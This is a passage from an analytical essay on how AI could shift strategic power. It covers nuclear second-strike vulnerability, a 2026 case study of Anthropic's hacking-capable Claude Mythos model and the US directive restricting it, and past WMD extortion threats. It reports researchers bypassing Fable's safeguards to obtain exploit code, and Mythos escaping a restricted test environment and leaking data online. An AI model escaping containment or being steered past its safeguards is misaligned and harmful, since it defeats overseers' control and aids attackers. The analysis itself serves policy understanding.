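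AI would have to pick out faint traces of submarines by combining many noisy sources, such as sonar, magnetic sensors that respond to steel hulls, and satellite radar that may detect a submarine's wake on the surface. Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that this could work. He also points to satellites that use pulses of light, which could detect submarines down to about 200 metres in clear weather. But he accepts that satellites would reveal a submarine's position only temporarily. To follow it, the attacker would need underwater drones, and most of today's drones have little endurance and can communicate secretly only over short distances.

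The defender could jam the sensors, play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers, or keep its submarines close to home behind its own sensors. Fearon passes on a suggestion that the United States, Russia and China could put missile submarines in large lakes.

A network of sensors across the oceans would take years to build, and rivals would notice it being built. The United States plans to launch the first satellite of a suitable radar network in 2028. Winter-Levy cites a study in which Tom Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least another 20 years. However, there is a partial precedent for a breakthrough. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the American navy became good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean, though it never became good enough for a splendid first strike.

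### Tracking mobile launchers

Russia and China also carry nuclear missiles on large trucks that move between hiding places in tunnels and under bridges or netting. AI is better suited to finding these trucks, because the United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine, and software could learn to recognise launchers from pictures of military parades.

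Striking a missile truck quickly matters as much as recognizing it. After driving in an unknown direction for ten minutes, a truck could be anywhere in an area four times as large as after five. If AI halves the time between a sighting and the arrival of a weapon, the attacker therefore has only a quarter of the area to destroy. The defender can undo this gain by driving its trucks twice as fast.

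Other countermeasures are just as simple. Netting over roads hides movements, and nine convincing decoys for each of 300 launchers would give the attacker 3,000 targets. In a crisis, the defender could also attack the satellites watching it. Edward Geist, a RAND researcher whose work Fearon draws on, argues that combining all the sensor data needed for a splendid first strike may be impossible for any computer. Winter-Levy is not sure he would make so strong a claim.

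Better analysis of existing images needs little new hardware, so an attacker could use it much sooner than a network of ocean sensors. It would also be almost invisible from outside, so a rival might not know that its missile trucks had become easier to find and might not buy more camouflage netting to hide them.

### Missile defence

A missile defence has to detect a launch, track perhaps hundreds of missiles flying at 20 times the speed of sound, and destroy them within about 30 minutes. AI could help predict the missiles' paths, tell warheads from decoys and design cheaper interceptors. Rivals would try to corrupt the AI's training data, for example by making their missile tests misleading.

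Most of the difficulty is economic. If an extra missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, the attacker can always afford to overwhelm the defence. Pimpale expects AI to cut the leader's costs for military hardware roughly tenfold by the mid-2030s by automating engineering and administration. In his example, the interceptor's price falls to $100,000, which gives the defender the cost advantage.

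Pimpale's figures do not quite support this. A tenfold cut would bring a $10 million interceptor down to $1 million, which only matches the cost of the missile. He also shows that research, development and administration make up roughly half to two-thirds of spending at two American rocket companies. If AI did all of that work for free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. A tenfold cut would require AI to remove most of the manufacturing costs too. Pimpale argues that much of the price of components also covers engineering and testing. This is plausible, but he has not shown that the savings would be large enough.

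Another problem with interceptors in orbit is that most of them are over the wrong part of the world at any moment. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay posted on an online forum, estimates that reliably stopping a single North Korean missile would take more than 1,600 of them. Even at $100,000 each, they would cost $160 million. The Trump administration estimated that Golden Dome, its planned missile shield, would take three years to build, which the essay calls generous. Rivals could use that time to build more missiles or find other ways of delivering a bomb. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that no missile defence could stop, and Fearon points out that a desperate state could smuggle bombs into its enemy's cities.

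Missile defence is more useful for stopping the few missiles that survive a first strike. Suppose an attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each launcher and intercepts 90 percent of the missiles fired by those that survive. If each launcher has one warhead, the chance that a given warhead gets through is 0.01 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. The chance that none of the 300 gets through is then 74 percent, compared with 5 percent without missile defence. To raise it to 90 percent, the defence would have to stop about 96.5 percent of the surviving missiles. Combining a first strike with missile defence is the strongest technical case for a disarming attack, but it requires both to work at once.

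### Command systems and shared weaknesses

Launchers depend on the same warning systems, codes and chains of command, so many could fail together, a possibility the arithmetic so far leaves out. Suppose an attacker has a 50 percent chance of disabling all 300 launchers through one flaw in those systems and, if that fails, a 99 percent chance of destroying each launcher independently. Its chance of escaping retaliation is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05, or about 52 percent. To have the same chance without exploiting the flaw, it would need about a 99.8 percent chance of destroying each launcher.

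An attack through a flaw in the software that carries a rival's nuclear orders is more worrying than a gradual improvement in targeting. The attacker needs one success instead of 300, and it may need no new satellites or missiles that would reveal its preparations. The defender may not know about the flaw until its orders fail to arrive. AI systems are already good at finding software flaws, while a network of ocean sensors for tracking submarines does not yet exist.

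Nuclear command systems are probably among the best protected in the world. The American one consists of more than 150 separate systems, including satellites, radars and airborne command posts. Some countries' command bunkers are 700 metres underground, where they could survive a direct nuclear hit. Fearon recommends separating command systems more strictly from outside networks and printing codes on paper. An attacker's software might need to stay inside the network for months, where it could be discovered. Its makers could test it only on a model of a system they had never fully seen.

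Silencing the commanders may not prevent retaliation either. British submarines carry a sealed letter in which the prime minister may have ordered the captain to fire if Britain has been destroyed. During the Cold War the Soviet Union built Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, to launch a retaliatory strike if the leadership appeared to be dead.

The effects of a cyber-attack would also usually be temporary, so an attacker would still have to destroy the weapons before the defender restored its communications. But even an hour's delay would help a great deal, because the attacker would no longer have to hit every launcher at the same moment.

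A single failure that affects many launchers at once can also ruin the attack. If there is a 10 percent chance that the defender is warned and launches its missiles before they are hit, the attacker's chance of success cannot exceed 90 percent, however good its targeting. An undetected type of decoy or a fault shared by the attacker's own missiles would have a similar effect. An attacker that calculated its odds by multiplying the separate chances of destroying each launcher would miss these risks.

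### Whether defenders could keep up

All the countermeasures take time. For Winter-Levy and Lalwani, the crucial question is whether threatened states adapt as fast as AI progress turns into military advantage. States that adapt too slowly will go through periods when their weapons are vulnerable.

Nuclear forces change slowly. According to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), construction of the first of America's new Columbia-class missile submarines began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and even modest changes to a warhead typically take about a decade. In *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster. By 2040 the field would have made a century of progress at the normal rate. The last of the twelve planned submarines would enter service facing technology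 fifty years more advanced than its designers had expected it to face at the end of its life.

The OpenAI paper offers this as an illustration, not a forecast, and lists questions that would have to be answered to judge it, including when AI will speed up militarily important science, whether it will make such discoveries inside a data centre where rivals cannot observe them, and how long states will be able to keep secrets. On the first question, expert opinion ranges from fears that AI could slow science down, by making wrong theories more useful, to Microsoft's aim of fitting 250 years of chemistry and materials science into 25. Pruet and colleagues worry that this uncertainty has produced a "false stability", in which governments do nothing because no particular danger seems certain enough to justify the expense.

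Sensors must be built and deployed before a discovery can be used to find submarines. Fearon stresses that the need for factories, testing and military training would also slow the leader. The defender's cheapest measures, such as netting and decoys, may be ready much sooner than the attacker's satellites. The danger is therefore greatest where a new capability is mostly software, as in image analysis and cyber-attack, because the defender gets the least warning.

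Superintelligence might also find a method that nobody has thought of. Rendall and colleagues suggest that people who speculate about whether it could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Fearon replies that once we allow AI any power consistent with physics, we can imagine endless threats and have no way to choose between policies. He admits he has no answer to an AI that could control the minds of a country's leaders. His argument is a good reason not to plan around unlimited powers, but it does not rule out an unforeseen method.

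A leader's chances would also depend on which country it wanted to disarm. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* rates success against China as unlikely, even though China has only about 600 warheads, because China's strong AI industry would help it respond. The essay considers Russia more vulnerable in the long run, despite its many weapons, because it has almost no ability to compete in AI. Smaller nuclear powers would be the easiest to disarm. On this view, a nuclear arsenal mainly gives a state time, which is of little use if the state cannot develop AI or obtain it from an ally.

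### What a partial advantage is worth

Even if AI made a first strike much better, a leader would have to decide whether the prize was worth the remaining risk. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for this. Leaving out the cost of mounting the attack, striking is worthwhile only if

gain > loss from retaliation × (1 − *π*) / *π*

where *π* is the chance that the strike prevents retaliation. At 5 percent, the gain would have to be 19 times the loss. At 90 percent, it would have to be only a ninth of the loss, but a ninth of several destroyed cities is still a very high price. The same paper assumes that a state with AGI would face no credible retaliation at all, so it takes for granted the point that Fearon disputes.

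Patell and Guest similarly say that the holder of a decisive strategic advantage would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation below an unacceptable level, which would require many demanding technical conditions to hold. They cite forthcoming work by Coates as well as Winter-Levy and Lalwani.

How much damage is unacceptable is a political judgement. Most academic strategists think that destroying 90 percent of Russia's or China's weapons would achieve little, because the rest could still devastate the United States. American governments have long disagreed. Their view, called damage limitation, is that losing two cities is much better than losing twenty. In the example of brinkmanship from the Cuban crisis, a state that puts its loss from war at 9 should accept a risk of war of up to 10 percent. If AI cut that loss to 4, the state should accept a risk of up to 20 percent. An imperfect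 ability to disarm a rival could therefore make threats more credible even if no one attempted a first strike.

The leader could also make a series of demands, each too small to justify a nuclear war, and back them with deniable sabotage and superior conventional forces. This is probably a more practical way to blackmail a nuclear power than trying to disarm it, although nobody can be sure which demand would provoke nuclear retaliation. Winter-Levy is sceptical of this approach because states have had very mixed success in using sanctions, cyber-attacks and propaganda to coerce nuclear-armed opponents.

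### Why a false belief can be dangerous

Lalwani doubts that a president would trust an AI system that reported the locations of all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. Most leaders probably would not trust it either. But one who did could start a nuclear war even if the report was wrong, and no safe test could reveal the error beforehand.

A rival's fear is a more likely source of trouble, because it can lead to a first strike that neither side wants. Suppose a state would lose 100 if its enemy struck first, 70 if it struck first itself, and nothing if neither did. It should strike only if it puts the chance of an enemy attack above 70 percent. Now suppose it believes, rightly or wrongly, that AI has made first strikes so effective that striking first would lose it only 20. It should then strike if it puts the chance of an enemy attack above 20 percent. The enemy can make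 the same calculation, which produces the reciprocal fear that Schelling described.

Fearon thinks a planned first strike is unlikely and that the more likely danger is this kind of mutual fear in a severe crisis. In another essay in Kreps and colleagues' volume, Miles Brundage warns that a state might feel it has to strike before a rival neutralises its deterrent.

Fear can also change how states run their nuclear forces long before any crisis. According to SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025), a state that doubts its ability to retaliate may adopt launch on warning, firing when its sensors report an attack instead of waiting for the first explosion. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that such states would have to take increasingly ambiguous signs of attack seriously. They might also let junior officers launch without orders from the capital, in case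 an attack cut communications. These steps make retaliation more certain, but they also make it easier for a faulty sensor or a frightened officer to start a war.

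## Claude Mythos: a company is first with a powerful hacking capability, 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic, an American AI company, announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it said could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic considered the model too dangerous for public release, so it chose which organisations could use it. In June the American government ordered the company to cut off all foreigners. No public report describes anyone using Mythos to make a threat, but the company, and later the government too, could decide who got the best available help in protecting their computers.

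### The announcement and Project Glasswing

The hacking ability was largely a by-product. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* attributes it to the model's general skill with software, since a model that can understand and change complex programs can also find their flaws. Any company that makes its models better at programming may therefore develop a similar capability without intending to, whereas an atomic bomb could only be built deliberately.

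By the time of the announcement, Mythos had found thousands of zero-days, some of them in software that people had tested for years. One was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used program for handling video, according to ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*. In *Anthropic’s Nuclear Bomb*, Krishnan (2026) describes Anthropic engineers with no formal security training who asked the model to look for serious flaws overnight and had working exploits the next morning.

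Anthropic had reason to expect misuse, because in November 2025 it had discovered Chinese state-sponsored groups using an earlier Claude model against about thirty companies and government agencies. It therefore set up Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Mythos so they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar. The eleven outside launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations also received access, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use.

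### How good it was

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos in April. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73 percent of the time at expert-level security puzzles, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also asked it to take over a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish the task, and did so in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

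The simulated network was easier to attack than many real ones. The model started with access to it, nobody was defending it, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty. AISI could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended system.

Sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating Mythos's hacking ability. The research group Epoch AI assessed this claim in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), distinguishing between two skills that attackers need, finding a flaw and building an exploit for it. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, most of which measured how well models build exploits. Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of three to 13 months.

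The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Epoch AI found that the number of serious flaws recorded by 21 organisations was 2.4 times its 2025 level in April and 3.6 times in May. But Anthropic was also paying for a much larger search than usual, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if somebody had paid to search with them. AISLE, a security startup, claimed that some small models that anyone can download could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, but recognising a known flaw is easier than finding a new one.

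A better test came from curl, heavily checked software for transferring data. Its maintainers had reportedly already used several AI tools on it. Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw "no evidence" that Mythos was better at finding problems than the earlier tools.

Anthropic also stood to gain from the alarm, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public and the story advertised its best product. Cyber Zen Heart, a Chinese technology commentator quoted by ChinaTalk, thought the restricted release reflected both genuine concern about safety and a wish to show pricing power.

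The sceptics have a good case about finding flaws but a weak one about exploiting them. Exploits matter more for coercion, because a flaw that nobody can exploit gives no power over its victim. Epoch AI concluded that the capability was not just hype. If it became widely available, people would have to fix flaws much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks.

### The directive of June 2026

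On 2 June Anthropic extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the first partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. It also predicts that many other companies will have comparable models within six to 12 months. On the same day President Trump signed an executive order asking AI companies to voluntarily let the government test new models for 30 days before release.

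A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released a newer model in two versions. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a few Glasswing partners. Fable 5, which had filters that blocked requests related to hacking, was available to the public.

On the afternoon of Friday 12 June the government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from both versions. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including the company's own employees. It took effect immediately. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut off both versions for everyone.

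The government's letter did not explain its concern in detail. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by researchers at Amazon, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify some software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that older and rival models, including one from China, could find the same flaws. If so, the order kept very little from attackers, though this rests on Anthropic's own tests. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent legal process with clear rules.

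The government soon backed down. On 26 June it let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). On 30 June it lifted the controls on both versions, and Fable was available to the public again the next day.

Anthropic made concessions too. It trained a new filter that blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 percent of the time, but it also refuses more harmless requests than before. It also promised government testers earlier access to its most powerful models, prompt warnings about misuse, and staff and computing power for joint research. The Commerce Department kept the right to bring the controls back if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed, according to Cyber Security News (2026).

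The government put similar pressure on OpenAI, Anthropic's main American competitor, asking it to limit its new GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

### How long the lead lasted

OpenAI was the first to catch up, at least on some tests. Its GPT-5.5 was on general release by 30 April, 23 days after the Mythos announcement. Willison (2026), who writes about software and AI, reported that AISI had found GPT-5.5 comparable to Mythos. GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4 percent on AISI's expert-level puzzles and Mythos averaged 68.6 percent, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

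But some early comparisons used an unfinished version of Mythos that was weaker than the one Glasswing partners received. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a newer version took over the simulated company network in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in three. The newer Mythos also completed a second network, which no earlier model had done. Ten attempts are too few to measure the gap precisely, but Epoch AI's broader set of tests also put Mythos well ahead.

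Chinese companies took longer. Several of them publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone can download, run and alter the models. Users can then remove the safeguards, and the maker cannot withdraw the model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated in July that models with published weights were four to seven months behind the best closed ones, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, rated the hacking ability of GLM-5.2, a model made by the Chinese company Z.ai, as similar to that of a Claude model released four months earlier. AISI's estimate for GLM-5.2 agreed with CAISI's.

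In July, AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. CAISI (2026) reports that Kimi K3 was far weaker than the best American models at building exploits but took over the simulated company network in one of ten attempts. Three months earlier, Mythos was the only model that had done this.

The next Chinese model, GLM-5.3, came close enough to Mythos 5 to worry its maker, Z.ai. The company held back the weights for two weeks while it tested the model's safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that it then published them under a licence that lets anyone use them. In Z.ai's own tests, the model matched Mythos 5 at finding flaws but not at exploiting them, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense*. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro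 closed that gap in the autumn. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls it the first model with published weights to reach that level.

| Model | Time after Mythos Preview | Result | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | under 1 month | Level on expert puzzles; took over the network in 3 of 10 attempts, against 6 for the newer Mythos | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | 2 months | Level with Claude models from November 2025 and February 2026 | AISI, CAISI |
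| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 3 months | Took over the network in 1 of 10 attempts | AISI and CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | 4 months | 84.5% against 83.8% for Mythos 5 on known flaws; 54.4% against 78.0% on exploits | Z.ai |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI) | 6 months, weights after 7 | Comparable to Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks | AISI |

Anthropic's forecast of six to 12 months was therefore about right for China and too long for OpenAI. Even Anthropic's lead over China was far shorter than the four-year American atomic monopoly. Rosen and Covino's estimate in *After Mythos*, that China was seven to eight months behind the United States, was also close.

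A company can stay ahead even if rivals soon match each of its models. By the time Moonshot matched Mythos 5, Anthropic had a stronger model. Stalin needed only to build a bomb to end the American nuclear monopoly, but a company that matches last June's AI still trails the leader. The newest model gives its owner a special advantage only against systems that older models cannot break into. If a victim's defences have not improved since June, last June's model is enough to do damage.

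A lead in software can also end through theft or carelessness. Before the announcement, Anthropic accidentally left information about Mythos publicly accessible, and during testing the model escaped from a restricted computer environment and leaked information onto the internet. Rosen and Covino think most leading AI companies could not stop a highly capable state or criminal group from stealing their models.

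Krishnan points to an earlier loss of this kind in 2017, when a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked hacking tools belonging to America's National Security Agency (NSA). The tools were useful for only a limited time, but that was long enough for others to use them in the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks, which hit hospitals and shipping companies and caused about $10 billion of damage.

### How those left out reacted

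Chinese commentary was less hostile than one might expect, given that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, favours restricting chip exports to China. One writer in the technology outlet GeekPark defended the decision to withhold the model. An anonymous Chinese security researcher thought it was sensible to let large companies check their own systems first.

The phrase "protection money" comes from Founder Park, a sister publication of GeekPark. Its writer imagined Amodei announcing that evil states and organisations would soon be able to attack everyone's software, and that Mythos would protect any upright company that shared Anthropic's values. Anthropic would then rank customers by how much they paid and how well their values matched its own. This was satire about what a company in that position could do, and Anthropic had made no such demand.

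The same writer expected Chinese companies to fall further behind once the best models were no longer sold to the public, because they could not study or imitate models they had no access to. So far they have not fallen further behind.

China-based analysts at IDC, a consulting firm, made the more practical complaint that Chinese companies would be exposed to software flaws for longer than Glasswing partners. China's banks, power companies, hospitals and government offices use much of the software in which Mythos had found flaws. Glasswing partners could learn about those flaws and repair them quickly, while Chinese companies had to find them unaided.

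The complaint is partly right. Maintainers of shared open-source software publish their repairs, so Chinese users can install them. But Chinese users do not learn of a flaw while it is still secret, and nobody in Glasswing is checking software used only in China. Some companies in a rival country do know about unrepaired flaws, and that country's government also has access to Mythos.

America's allies were only slightly better placed. By early June the British government had tested Mythos, and after weeks of talks Anthropic had offered the European Union access. The EU lost that access within days, when the directive took effect, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The directive also shut out security staff at foreign partner organisations. Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026), in *When AI Agents Attack*, took the directive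 as proof that a single state can abruptly change who may use such models, and they want Europe to depend less on American ones.

Nine days before the directive, Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) set out two courses for middle powers, countries with some influence but no leading AI company of their own. They could align with the United States or China, offering data, energy or favourable treatment in return for access, or they could work together by sharing information about threats, bargaining with AI companies as a bloc and setting up channels for use in a crisis. Chatham House preferred cooperation and warned that alignment does not guarantee access when countries need it most. The directive then showed how quickly a friendly government could withdraw access.

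Some organisations have already turned to Chinese models. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had to investigate a break-in involving OpenAI's models. Axios reports that leading American models refused to help because of their safeguards, so Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model. Each such refusal weakens any leverage the leader has over those who depend on it.

### Leverage and blackmail

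A party has leverage when others need something it can withhold. Blackmail also requires a demand and a threat to do harm if the victim refuses. The two overlap when the harm is withholding something vital, as when Truman stopped the French army's supplies in 1945.

Anthropic had leverage, but no one has reported that it blackmailed anybody. It set security requirements for its partners and planned to charge for Mythos once the free credits ran out, which are ordinary business terms even if the customers were frightened. In a protection racket, the seller will do the damage if the victim does not pay, whereas Anthropic was offering help against other people's attacks. Founder Park's satire does describe a real temptation, though, because a company that alone could both break into its customers' systems and repair them would have a great deal of power over the price.

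The American government came closer to coercion, with Anthropic as its target. Amodei had resisted official requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily, according to a Politico report that Bove cites. The directive then made the company's best products unusable, and the government lifted it after Anthropic promised closer cooperation. This has the structure of compellence, though calling it blackmail would be unfair because a state has every right to regulate dangerous products. Anthropic also can't be sure that complying will end the threat, because the Commerce Department can impose the same penalty again. Bove notes that this possibility could also have hurt Anthropic's planned share sale.

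Anthropic's relationship with the US government was already tense. Earlier in the year, the Defense Department had labelled the company a "supply-chain risk" because it would not let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. The first company with a capability may therefore keep it only as long as its government allows.

The US government made no demand of the EU or other allies when it cut them off. It said it feared hostile users would get around the safeguards. But an ally that has lost access once may be more accommodating next time, even without a threat. At about the same time, the G7, a group of large industrial democracies, was discussing a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to advanced AI. Such a scheme would help those countries defend themselves and also give them a reason to keep their trusted status.

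The United States may also have used Mythos to attack. Chatham House mentions reports that Anthropic engineers help the NSA use the model in cyber operations against adversaries, but gives no details of the targets or results. If the reports are true, the United States used its lead for secret operations, which involve no demands and are the use that best suits a deniable weapon.

Krishnan expects much more coercion than this. He compares Mythos to the atomic bomb, which he says let states coerce others without first defeating them in battle, and he thinks similar models will give nearly anyone that power. The comparison is weak because the atomic monopoly won the United States few concessions, although a cheap, deniable weapon would be easier to use. His worry about how many people will have the capability, including criminals who already use hacking for extortion, is better founded.

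Project Glasswing also made blackmail harder. Once a partner repaired a flaw, neither the NSA nor anyone else could exploit it on an updated computer. A government that wanted to coerce others with Mythos would have had to keep the most useful flaws secret, which would have left its own companies exposed to any rival that found them.

### What the delay bought

The argument for restricting access is that it gave defenders a head start. The security company Palo Alto Networks says that in three weeks with Mythos and similar models, it did as much testing as it would normally do in a year. AISI also regards the gap between closed models and ones anyone can download as time to prepare. For Mythos Preview, that gap was about seven months, from April until Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November.

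This argument holds despite OpenAI's rapid progress. GPT-5.5 was publicly available in April, but AISI and CAISI switched off the safeguards on American models to measure the models' capabilities, and the public versions keep them on. An attacker who wanted comparable help without having to bypass safeguards had to wait for a Chinese model.

In June the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI models specialised for cyber-attack were only months away. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'Act now': Five Eyes warns that AI models specialized for cyber attacks*, reports that the alliance called for the whole of society to respond before then.

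Flaws are now easier to find than to repair. According to Krishnan, in mid-April fewer than one percent of the flaws Mythos had found had a repair. Anthropic's June figure of more than 10,000 counts flaws found, not repaired, and the company agreed that checking, reporting and repairing them had become the bottleneck. If defenders knew of 10,000 serious flaws and repaired 1,000 a month, 3,000 would be left after seven months, and an attacker might need only one. A repair also protects users only once they install it, which is hard to do on a pacemaker or in a nuclear power station.

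The head start also went to relatively few. Glasswing had about 200 members after the June expansion, while Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers would need access to the most advanced tools. Krishnan points out that most water utilities and hospitals cannot afford the staff to act on Mythos's findings. Rosen and Covino argue that restricting access helps defenders only if those who have the model quickly share what they learn.

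In October researchers disclosed so many critical flaws in widely used software that people called the month "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, treats the disclosures as a possible sign that the dangers of AI hacking had begun to appear. He had doubted that models with published weights would add much risk, and the events made him reconsider. Late that month Binance, a large cryptocurrency exchange, paused withdrawals after a suspected theft of billions of dollars, though such exchanges were being robbed long before AI could help thieves.

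A surge in disclosures is hard to interpret, because it can mean that defenders are finding old flaws before attackers do. Lambert saw the strain on emergency security teams as a sign that the system was working. The benefit of the delay is uncertain, because we can't observe what would have happened if Mythos had gone on public sale in April. The delay probably helped the large software companies, which had the model and the engineers to act on its findings. A small hospital running old software in November faced attackers with a model about as good as Mythos 5, and may have gained nothing from the previous seven months.

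## Extortion by groups with weapons of mass harm

Most hackers who threaten small hospitals are criminals after money. A group like that, with no army or territory, might try to extort a government if it had a weapon able to kill thousands. People have made such threats in the United States since at least October 1970, when, according to Gizmodo, someone threatened to blow up Orlando, Florida, unless he received $1 million. As far as anyone knows, none of the people who claimed to have a nuclear bomb had one.

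### Nuclear threats by letter

In May 1974 the FBI received a letter threatening to set off a nuclear bomb in Boston unless the writer got $200,000. The government sent scientists to search the city. They and their equipment landed at different airports, and they had no power drills to fit radiation detectors into their rented vans, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2023). The threat was a hoax, but the muddled search led the government to create the Nuclear Emergency Search Team (NEST). Its members were weapons scientists and technicians who kept their ordinary jobs and deployed when a threat seemed serious.

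Richelson (2009), in *The Nuclear Emergency Search Team, 1974-1996*, counts more than 100 nuclear extortion threats and incidents in those years, only a dozen of which required the team to deploy. Team members gave The Christian Science Monitor higher figures, putting threats in the low hundreds and those that needed a response at about 30.

The team usually started with the letter. Its scientists assessed whether the writer understood nuclear physics, and a computer checked for copying by comparing the wording with thousands of pages of published material, from newspaper articles to spy novels. A language specialist looked for clues to the writer's identity. Sometimes ordinary police work was enough. Reed describes an early extortionist, a 14-year-old, who was identified by his handwriting.

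Some hoaxes were harder to dismiss. In 1975 someone threatened to destroy New York unless paid $30 million, and enclosed a drawing that showed real knowledge of nuclear physics. The FBI left a fake ransom at the agreed place, but nobody collected it and the writer never got in touch again. That November a writer calling himself "Fision" claimed to have hidden a bomb on the Union Oil company's property around Los Angeles. NEST searched and found nothing, and the writer went to prison.

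Two other extortionists had real material. In 1979 an employee of a General Electric nuclear plant in North Carolina stole some uranium, left a vial of it outside the manager's office and demanded $100,000. The uranium was not enriched enough for a bomb, so he threatened to send samples to newspapers and anti-nuclear groups. Investigators correctly inferred from his letter that he had little technical training and probably worked at the plant, and soon arrested him.

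The following year, a man who said he had lost $750,000 gambling sent a casino near Lake Tahoe a bomb containing nearly half a ton of dynamite. He demanded $3 million in exchange for instructions on moving the bomb safely. Technicians from the FBI, the army and NEST studied it for more than 30 hours, evacuated the building and tried to disarm it, but it exploded and destroyed much of the casino. The bomber never got the money, and a court later convicted him.

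A company or city might have paid an extortionist in secret, but nothing in these accounts suggests that any did. The hoaxers had no weapon to show, and anyone who arranged to collect the money gave the FBI a chance to catch him.

### Aum Shinrikyo

Unlike the letter-writers, Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult, had money, trained scientists and its own laboratories. After failing to win influence through elections, it set up its first weapons laboratory in 1990 and concentrated on biological weapons, according to The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo’s legacy of toxic terror*. Over the next three years, its members released biological agents in and around Tokyo several times without injuring anyone, and nobody noticed the first attacks. Bleek, in *CNS Issue Brief*, calls this the most extensive biological weapons programme by a non-state group yet discovered, and notes that repeated failure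 did not deter the cult.

The cult had more success with chemical weapons. On 20 March 1995 it released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo underground, killing thirteen people and injuring more than 5,500, according to *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists* (Zanders, 2016). *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (CNAS, 2011) reports that Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary who led the main study of the cult's weapons work, thought chemical weapons were more accessible to terrorists because biological ones require hands-on laboratory skill.

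Aum made no demand before the subway attack and denied responsibility afterwards, partly because no government could have conceded what it wanted. According to OODA Loop, Aum's scientists hoped to hasten the doomsday their leader had foretold.

Even with more ordinary aims, Aum would have had reasons not to bargain. Announcing its weapons would have brought the police to its laboratories, as the attack did within days. The weapons were also unreliable. Because Aum attacked in secret, it could fail several times and try again, but an extortionist whose demonstration fails has alerted the police and no longer has a credible threat.

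After the attack, several prominent American officials and scholars predicted that terrorists would cause mass casualties with such weapons within five or ten years. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) takes a sceptical look at these forecasts almost 25 years later. By then, no group had used a biological or nuclear weapon to kill on the predicted scale. That record is reassuring, but it comes from a time when a group had to supply its own expertise.

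### What an extortionist needs

To succeed, an extortionist has to prove that he has the weapon, avoid arrest, ask for something the victim can give, and make the victim believe that complying will end the threat. The table compares four of these cases with a data theft in 2025.

| Case | Proof | Safety from arrest | Demand | Promise to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 1975 | A drawing | Never caught, but never collected | $30 million | Not to set off the bomb |
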